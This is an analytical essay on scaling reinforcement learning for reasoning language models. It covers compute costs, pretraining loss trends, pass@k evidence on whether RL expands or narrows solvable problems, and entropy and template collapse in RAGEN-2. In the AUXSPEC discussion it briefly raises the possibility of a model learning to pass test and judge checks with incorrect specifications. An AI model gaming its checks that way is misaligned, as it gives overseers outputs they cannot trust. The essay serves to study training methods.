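By Ord's rule, each row brings the same gain as tripling the number of reasoning tokens. The second row is good value because the company pays 9% more for training once and avoids tripling the cost of every answer. From the fourth row on, almost the whole training bill grows tenfold with each row. Ord estimated that the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

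Grok 4 seems to have been the first prominent model to reach the third row. At its launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart that suggested its RL compute about equalled its pretraining compute. Most of the other public estimates come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025:

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |
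| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | – | about 100% |

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Microsoft and Nvidia needed so little RL partly because they had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models, so the share of compute they used for RL is a poor guide to what o1 or o3 needed.

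OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the training compute. Epoch AI predicted that if companies kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, it would reach the level of the largest training runs within about a year, perhaps by 2026. Growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute in general, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

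The forecast about compute was reasonable, and xAI's RL compute caught up only two months later. In October 2025 Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. No leading company seems to have published its RL share for 2026, so outsiders can't check whether growth then slowed as predicted. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. Epoch AI had put the largest runs above that level in the spring of 2025. If McCandlish's figure includes RL, as it appears to, Anthropic made large improvements without enormous RL runs.

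Progress has not visibly slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception is an index built on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Recent RL has not concentrated on that kind of task. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous blogger, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024 and then held roughly steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects was the effect of large-scale reasoning RL arriving there a year later. If that is right, RL gives each company one lasting increase in its rate of progress, which is better than the slowdown that Epoch AI had thought possible.

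The training bill also matters less than Ord's table suggests, because the final run is a small part of a company's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. If OpenAI had made its final runs 5.5 times as expensive, as in the step from the third row of the table to the fourth, its spending on research compute would have risen by about 43%, assuming its experiments cost no more than before. A fast-growing company could afford that, but the next step would roughly quadruple the enlarged budget. FLOP counts also understate the relative cost of RL. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses 5–20% of chips' capacity, against 15–35% for pretraining, so the same number of operations costs perhaps two or three times as much.

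### The price of thinking longer

Ord concludes that companies will have to rely on inference compute for most further gains. In the first reasoning models, RL helped mainly by letting the model make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times as long in one of Ord's examples. A company pays for training once, but it pays for those longer chains every time somebody uses the model.

Epoch AI agrees that most of the gain comes through longer outputs but doubts that the expense lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. That is at the low end of the five- to tenfold yearly fall that Epoch AI estimates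 for a given level of capability. At the high end, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Part of the trend may come from small models that imitate larger ones and perform better on benchmarks than in use. Even so, Ord's exchange rate gives the cost of a new ability when it first appears, and that cost soon falls.

The exchange rate, which is how much longer a weaker model must think to match one with more RL, also assumes that thinking longer would let the weaker model catch up. Epoch AI argues that for many of the long software tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, no amount of inference compute would have been enough before RL. An agent that loses track of a task after twenty minutes will not finish it if given another week. For tasks like these, Ord's figures understate what RL contributes. They may still be accurate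 for the AIME, where earlier models could already solve some of the problems.

### Pretraining after the stall

Ord wrote that RL had kept progress going after pretraining "had stalled", a common view in 2025. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the last. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the same month as Ord's essay, described a pause that happened because companies had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance and were short of chips. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 500,000 processors, and continuing the old trend would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months.

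In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

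The earlier part of this record supports Ord. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from reasoning models and other work after pretraining. Pretraining at OpenAI had stalled or nearly stalled, but Ord wrongly treated the stall as permanent, and the gloomiest conclusion of his essay depends on that assumption.

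The significance of the bend in 2026 is less certain. Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi, who doubts it. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some real progress in the earlier years and make the later acceleration look too large. The change in tokens would not produce the fall in 2026. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, also drops sharply at an unreleased model from November. This makes it unlikely that the shape is purely an artefact.

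The new pace may not last, though. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two years of delayed pretraining work arrived at once, around March 2026, and criticises METR for leaving out this explanation. If gw is right, some of the steep fall came from clearing that backlog.

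Either way, it changes the cost calculation for RL. Ord's slopes describe how a given kind of model improves with more RL, but a better starting model can gain more from the same amount of RL, as Cursor found with its coding agents. A company that spends more on pretraining can also increase RL in proportion and stay near the third row of the cost table.

### The mathematics of 2026

OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. These results make it hard to maintain Ord's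 closing suggestion that the industry might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, however much RL compute it takes to match the gain from a given amount of inference compute.

It is much harder to say how much RL contributed to these results. OpenAI gives the loss of the base model but no figure for RL compute, no description of the training tasks and no comparison of the same base model with more and less RL. Pachocki describes RL, along with prompting and fine-tuning, as a way to elicit abilities that pretraining has already created. The same post acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, so loss alone cannot explain a model's abilities. thezvi also questions whether the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

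Kaplan, by contrast, lists solving science problems among the things that the RL stage teaches. The two accounts are compatible if pretraining supplies the knowledge and RL the ability to work with it for hours, but a company would spend its next billion dollars differently depending on which account it believed. A useful experiment would give a 2026 base model only as much RL as o1 received, or give GPT-4o's base model as much RL as a 2026 model gets, and test the resulting model on the same open problems. No company seems to have published such an experiment.

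## Whether trained models solve problems their starting models cannot

A higher pass@1 need not mean that a model can solve new problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving starting models and their RL-trained versions hundreds of attempts at each problem. The researchers concluded that current RL methods made models more reliable without adding new reasoning abilities, and often left them able to solve fewer problems than before. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, and researchers have argued about the finding ever since.

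### The crossing curves

The study compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and problems that include images. For maths, the starting models were mainly Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another team had trained them with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points on Minerva, a maths benchmark. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

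Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others as training went on:

| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled, while the model lost about 43 problems that it had been able to solve within 256 attempts.

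An invented test with two problems shows how both can happen at once. Suppose RL raises the success rate on problem A from 0.30 to 0.90 and lowers it on problem B from 0.02 to 0.001. The average over the two problems is then:

| Attempts (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.61 |

The trained model does better with up to six attempts and worse with seven or more, so it is the better choice for someone who takes only one answer. But it needs nearly 700 attempts for an even chance of solving problem B, while the starting model needed 35. The trained model can still solve problem B in principle, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. The dispute is therefore about what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

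The study's evidence that RL fails to widen a model's range is stronger than its evidence that RL narrows it. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, the models trained with three of them had slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on the 821 problems, and all six models did on the easier MATH500 set. Pass@1, by contrast, more than doubled in every case. Yue and colleagues also argue that the starting model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

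By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on solutions written by that stronger model) beat its base model at every k. The small model could evidently learn to solve more problems, so its size was not what limited RL.

### How training loses rare successes

GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often this happens with groups of eight. The last column adds the chance that a test with 256 attempts would count the same problem as solved:

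| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no success | Chance of a success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts will usually count as within its range, but nine out of ten times the problem appears in training, it provides no signal because every attempt fails. In the run by Yue and colleagues, which used 128 problems per step, each problem came up about 29 times in 450 steps. A problem whose success rate stayed at 0.2% had a 63% chance of never being solved during the run.

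This explains why RL fails to learn such problems, but not why the model gets worse at them. Zhou's explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every problem. While the hard problem provides no signal, updates from easier ones make the model favor its usual approaches even more (the loss of entropy examined in the RAGEN-2 experiments), and the unusual approach that sometimes solved the hard problem becomes even rarer. If the model samples a success early enough, that success gets a large advantage and training can build on it, but otherwise the model may never sample one.

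On this account, the training objective itself is not to blame. With unlimited samples and a penalty for straying from the starting model, the best policy would turn a success rate p into

p e^β / (p e^β + 1 − p)

where β is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. This is higher than p for any positive β. With β = 5, a success rate of 1% becomes 60%. The loss comes from estimating each update from a handful of attempts.

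Zhou tested the idea by changing GRPO for the problems at risk. The method takes eight attempts from the starting model at each problem. If they all fail, it replaces the usual update on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Over three repeats with Qwen2.5-7B, this gave higher pass@1 and higher success at large k than ordinary GRPO. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving problems that the starting model had rarely solved, as the explanation predicts.

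### More evidence for sharpening

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, says bluntly that RL sharpens a model and does not expand it. The book's test is too small to show that RL narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Pass@64 on 30 problems fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 solved problems to 19. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that its starting model had missed, which is slightly more informative. Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result.

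Two other small studies also suggest that RL mainly helps with problems the starting model can already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school-level maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the starting model solved all 29. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested questions in which a change of physical conditions makes a familiar formula invalid. RL brought a 9-billion-parameter model up to the level of the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it rarely helped with the kinds of question that the starting model had never solved in 64 attempts. More training or a different reward did not change this.

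The broadest check is by Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who compared 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models on physics and maths. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem under a limit on output length and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from answering before the tokens run out.
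- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often among finished answers.
- *Reach* is the trained model's score on problems where all eight of the starting model's attempts finished with a wrong answer, minus the same quantity with the models swapped.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models could recover much of this by writing for longer. On problems where RL helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44% at that limit, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. Sixteen of the models had trained with limits high enough that their starting models nearly always finished. At those limits, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics and finishing added 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points on physics across all 20 models and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test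 sets.

Eight failed attempts is a lenient standard for calling a problem unsolved. A starting model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, so the trained models had plenty of chances to solve problems counted as beyond their starting models. Yang also resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of those wins held up. However, physics made up little or none of the training for most of these models, so the maths results are the fairer test. The definition also excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens, although Yang concedes that settling on the right approach in time is a skill.

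Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in an answer RL makes a difference. In their main experiment, RL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and its pass@16 from 30% to 40%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain.

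At k = 256, this mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The base model's tokens therefore still led to solutions that the trained model had become unlikely to find, which supports the idea that RL crowds them out. However, the 4% of tokens borrowed from the trained model may not be a small contribution, because they nearly doubled the average length of the answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The mixture's score therefore doesn't show that the base model has the same ability as the trained model, even though the base model wrote most of the tokens.

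### Runs that reached new problems

The best-known counterclaim came from NVIDIA researchers, who argued in 2025 that their method, ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), can widen the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL trains for thousands of steps, periodically replaces the reference copy of the model, and takes measures to keep the model's choices varied. The researchers argued that narrowing occurs in fields such as maths, where the starting models have already had a lot of training.

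*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by some of ProRL's developers, then tested the models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its 1.5-billion-parameter starting model did not, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

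The evidence partly supports ProRL's claim. On a few puzzle types, the first version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. For the second version, new solutions made up 3.6% of successes outside maths but only 0.7% in maths, which fits the argument about well-practised fields. But with longer training, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and performance stagnated or began to fall.

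*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger expansion. The team trained models to turn a plain-language programming problem into a formal specification, a precise statement of what a correct program must do, written in the proof language Lean. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,500 examples and then applied RL, which raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of 300 test problems and the fine-tuned model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and failed on one that the fine-tuned model solved. Both failed on ten.

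The reward in this run gave partial credit: 0.1 for a specification that failed to compile, 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests, and normally 1 for one that passed every check. In 37% of the groups for specification tasks, no attempt passed, so a pass-or-fail reward would have provided no signal. With partial credit, rewards differed between attempts in 87.9% of those groups. About 40% of each training batch consisted of repair tasks, in which the model had to correct a failed attempt using error messages or a judge's comments. Partial credit and repair tasks thus gave the model ways to learn from problems that would give ordinary GRPO no signal.

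Some of the 33 new solutions may be wrong. Tests and language-model judges decided which specifications passed, and human reviewers confirmed only 90 of 100 accepted specifications. The reward used the same kinds of check, and a model trained that way may learn to pass them with incorrect specifications. But pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on a separate benchmark that compares each specification with an expert's version on test cases. The improvement is therefore mostly real, even if the count of 33 is a little high.

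*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the clearest case of a starting model with no measurable success. The researchers used artificial problems at five difficulty levels. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.01%. The RL model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It is very unlikely that RL started from lucky successes on problems this hard. More likely, the model learned a method on easier problems and applied it to the harder ones. If so, training on easier problems can add solutions to harder ones as well as remove them, because the model uses the same weights for both.

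Other researchers have changed the training method to handle groups of attempts that contain only failures. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first find problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts. They fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these, run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeat the cycle for three rounds, using only about 60 worked solutions in total. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This is evidence for the combination of fine-tuning and RL, not for RL alone, since Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

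Training can also target success within K attempts instead of one. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which rises with p at the rate K(1 − p)^(K − 1). For K = 8, that rate is 0.66 for problem A in the invented test, where p starts at 0.30, and 6.9 for problem B, where p starts at 0.02. The same small increase in p therefore counts about ten times as much on problem B as on problem A, whereas under pass@1 it counts equally on both. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, improved pass@256 with an objective of this kind, but they report the gain over an earlier method, not over the starting model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also changes the objective, describes a model that solved every problem its starting model and a GRPO-trained copy solved, plus three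 more.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the RL model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. The paper presents this as proof that RL enlarges what agents can do, but the two models differed on only six questions, five of which the RL model solved. Two equally good models would split six questions at least that unevenly about a fifth of the time.

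Zhai and colleagues also propose that RL widens a model's range on tasks with dependent steps but not in maths, where the starting model and the RL model each solved 84 of 100 problems. However, they did not train on maths, so this result does not show what RL on maths would do. Their finding about imitation is firmer. A copy of the model fine-tuned on worked searches for the same training questions solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The RL model solved nine that this copy missed, and the copy solved one that the RL model missed.

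The table sets out the comparisons that counted which problems each model solved:

| Comparison | Attempts per problem | Solved only by the starting model | Solved only by the RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 (30 problems) | up to 1,024 | 4 | 0 |
| Verma, maths (30) | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL v2 (3,404) | 1,024 to 16,384 | 175 | 48 |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-step searches (100) | 64 | 1 | 5 |
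| Wang and colleagues, specifications (300) | 256 | 1 | 33 |

If RL had changed nothing, chance would still put some problems in both columns, in about equal numbers. Only the ProRL and specification results are too lopsided to reasonably attribute to chance, and they are lopsided in opposite directions.

### Whether pass@k measures ability

Repeated attempts can succeed by luck, especially in maths, where a checker usually looks only at the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and almost certainly in the 8,192 attempts that Wu and colleagues allowed. A model's wrong answers are not random guesses, but a model whose answers vary more is more likely to reach the right one by luck. This favours the starting model, because RL tends to make final answers less varied.

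To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On the AIME, they found one for five of six clear cases for the starting model and four of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore explains little of their result, and it can't explain the similar pattern in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests. Guessing is a more serious concern for AIME scores based on thousands of attempts.

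Limits on output length can bias the comparison in RL's favour. If the starting model runs out of tokens on most attempts at a problem, it may fail even at a large k, although it would succeed with a higher limit. Yang recommends comparing the two models at or above the limit used in training. When Yang tested ProRL's second version on physics at its training limit of 8,000 tokens, the whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. Some of the gain in AUXSPEC may also come from finishing more answers, since that reward gave nothing to attempts that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

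The result also depends on which model counts as the start. For maths, Yue and colleagues mostly began with models that had only been pretrained. ProRL began with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that could already solve a wider range of problems, and so had less to gain. Wang and colleagues compared their RL model with the fine-tuned version, which was the right choice for isolating the effect of RL. The original Qwen model solved 14.3% of the problems in four attempts, and fine-tuning had raised that to 40.7% before RL began. But fine-tuning also lowered scores on every general test of maths, science and programming, and RL then recovered about half or more of each drop. An ability that RL restores would look new in a comparison with the fine-tuned model.

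For agents, a large k is often impractical. At 131,000 tokens per rollout, the average in the coding set-up described earlier, 256 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take almost 17 billion tokens. Most users would also have no way to pick out the one successful attempt, and an agent can't undo a failed attempt that sent an email or altered a database. Results at large k are more relevant in practice for formal proofs, where a program can check every attempt.

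Agent studies therefore tend to use fewer attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air as an agent that searches for knowledge, and its best result from two attempts exceeded the starting model's best from 16. Cursor has published a similar best-of-K comparison for its coding agent. For a company deciding whether to train an agent, a more than eightfold reduction in attempts may be reason enough. It does not show that the starting model would still be behind after 256 attempts, and in the invented test a lead at small k disappeared by the seventh attempt.

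### What separates the results

The runs differ most clearly in whether training gets any signal from problems that the starting model almost never solves. Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from runs with pass-or-fail rewards and modest groups of attempts, which provide very little of this signal. The runs with partial credit or a teacher's solutions provide more, and they show the biggest gains at large k. Yue and colleagues' own experiments fit this pattern. Raising the number of attempts per group from 8 to 32 slightly improved success at large k, although the starting model still finished ahead.

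Familiarity with the task probably matters too. Qwen models have seen a lot of competition maths before RL begins, so there may be few methods left for RL to discover. Formal specifications and artificial puzzles leave more room for discovery. But unfamiliarity is not enough on its own, because the physics study found large gains and no change in what the model could solve at all.

Training length has no consistent effect. In Yue and colleagues' run, each further 150 steps lowered pass@256, with the same pass-or-fail reward and the same 2,000 problems. The ProRL model was trained for far longer, with safeguards against that decline, but still stopped solving more than three questions for each one it began to solve. More steps can teach a model a new method only if some of its attempts begin to use that method and the reward favours those attempts.

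These comparisons all use much smaller models and RL runs than the leading companies do, and most of the models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. A stronger starting model solves more problems at least occasionally, so ordinary RL has more successes to reinforce. Its developers can also use larger groups of attempts per problem and more varied environments. The claim that RL only sharpens existing abilities therefore fits many small maths runs, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a company can achieve with a better reward and a thousand times the compute.

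## How reasoning became repetitive in the RAGEN-2 experiments

When RL makes a model fall back on its usual approaches, its entropy normally drops. Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. For a single token it is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each token the model could pick next, and the sum runs over all of them. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, H is 0.69 with natural logarithms. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, at 99% and 1% it is 0.06, and when the model is certain it is zero. Training software reports the average over all the tokens in a batch.

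Developers measure entropy to detect when a model has stopped exploring and always makes the same choice. In the RAGEN-2 experiments of 2026, some agents passed this check even though their reasoning no longer depended on the task they were given.

### Why training on rewards lowers entropy

Suppose a model starts a type of problem by factoring 90% of the time and by substituting 10% of the time. If factoring has the higher success rate, rollouts that use it earn above-average rewards, so RL makes factoring even more likely and entropy falls. If substitution has the higher success rate, RL makes it more likely and entropy rises, at least at first. The first case is more common because the choices a pretrained model makes most often are usually its better ones.

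Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this more generally in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Entropy falls when a token's log-probability and its advantage have a positive covariance, meaning that more likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages. In their runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout.

A fall in entropy can lead to further falls. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. As entropy fell, the rollouts in each group became more alike and earned similar rewards, which left little to reinforce. The agent stopped improving, although the training run did not crash.

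### A ceiling predicted from entropy

Cui and colleagues found the same fall in 11 open models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy dropped by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The researchers fitted this curve:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is the score on validation problems, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. Since exp(0) = 1, a model with no entropy left scores b − a. Entropy cannot go below zero, so b − a is also the ceiling. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the curve gives:

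| Entropy H | Predicted score R |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.436 |
| 0.3 | 0.530 |
| 0.1 | 0.579 |
| 0 | 0.600 |

On this account, a model's score rises as its entropy falls, and it effectively stops improving when the entropy runs out. A fit to the first 36 steps of a run predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

The same team's remedies showed that the ceiling was not fixed. Clip-Cov leaves a small fraction of the tokens with the highest covariance out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% on seven maths benchmarks with KL-Cov, against 45.8% with GRPO. When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. If a and b were fixed, higher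 entropy should have meant a lower score, so b − a can be a ceiling only for runs that do nothing to control entropy.

Later work cast further doubt on a simple link between entropy and performance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model an entropy bonus whenever its entropy fell below the starting level. The model's AIME score kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, which had flattened early. They also found that, in models trained only on maths, entropy had a correlation of −0.89 with scores on a programming benchmark and +0.63 with scores on an instruction-following benchmark. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that other teams have improved models by deliberately lowering entropy.

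Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with one run of each. The objectives' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One objective pushed entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71% of MATH500. Entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, so part of the variety a model loses when entropy falls is variety among its failed attempts.

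Methods for controlling entropy have also had mixed results. Verma first tried giving the search agent a constant bonus for entropy. A small bonus did not stop the fall, and a large one made the agent write incoherent text. Loosening the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, only delayed the collapse. Clip-Cov, set to leave out about one token in 5,000, worked better. The swings in entropy shrank, and at step 750 it was still drifting slowly down towards about 0.64 without having collapsed. But in the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The model had begun to write until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. Almost every attempt then failed, which left hardly any signal to help it recover.

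### Reasoning that fits any task

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained small agents in four main environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner may be permanently stuck. In FrozenLake, it crosses a grid of ice with holes, sometimes moving in a direction it did not choose, and earns a reward only for reaching the goal. In MetaMathQA, it answers maths questions and earns less reward with each retry. In Countdown, it uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. The team also used web search, an online shop and programming problems.

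The standard agent was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that wrote some reasoning before each action. It trained for up to 400 steps, each with 16 rollouts of eight tasks. The tasks were short, with at most ten actions in Sokoban or FrozenLake, whereas coding agents may work for dozens of turns.

As training went on, the agents' reasoning stayed fluent and varied but became interchangeable between tasks. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. They describe it with a standard identity from information theory:

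H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is everything the agent has seen so far, and Z is the reasoning it writes next. H(Z) is the total variety of its reasoning. Entropy monitors track H(Z|X), the variety that remains when the agent faces the same situation repeatedly. The mutual information, I(X;Z), is how much the reasoning reveals about the situation that prompted it.

Take two Sokoban puzzles that come up equally often, and an agent that picks at random from a few stock paragraphs. Paragraph A might be "I should plan ahead, avoid the walls and push the box towards the target", which suits either puzzle. Paragraph E might be "I need to get below the box and push it up", which suits only the second. Three possible agents would give these values:

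| Agent | Paragraphs used on puzzle 1 | Paragraphs used on puzzle 2 | Entropy H(Z\|X) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable reasoning | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Varied reasoning that fits the puzzle | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Less varied reasoning that fits the puzzle | A, B | E, F | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Entropy is the same for the first two agents and makes the third look worse than the first. Mutual information distinguishes the agent that ignores the puzzle from the two that respond to it.

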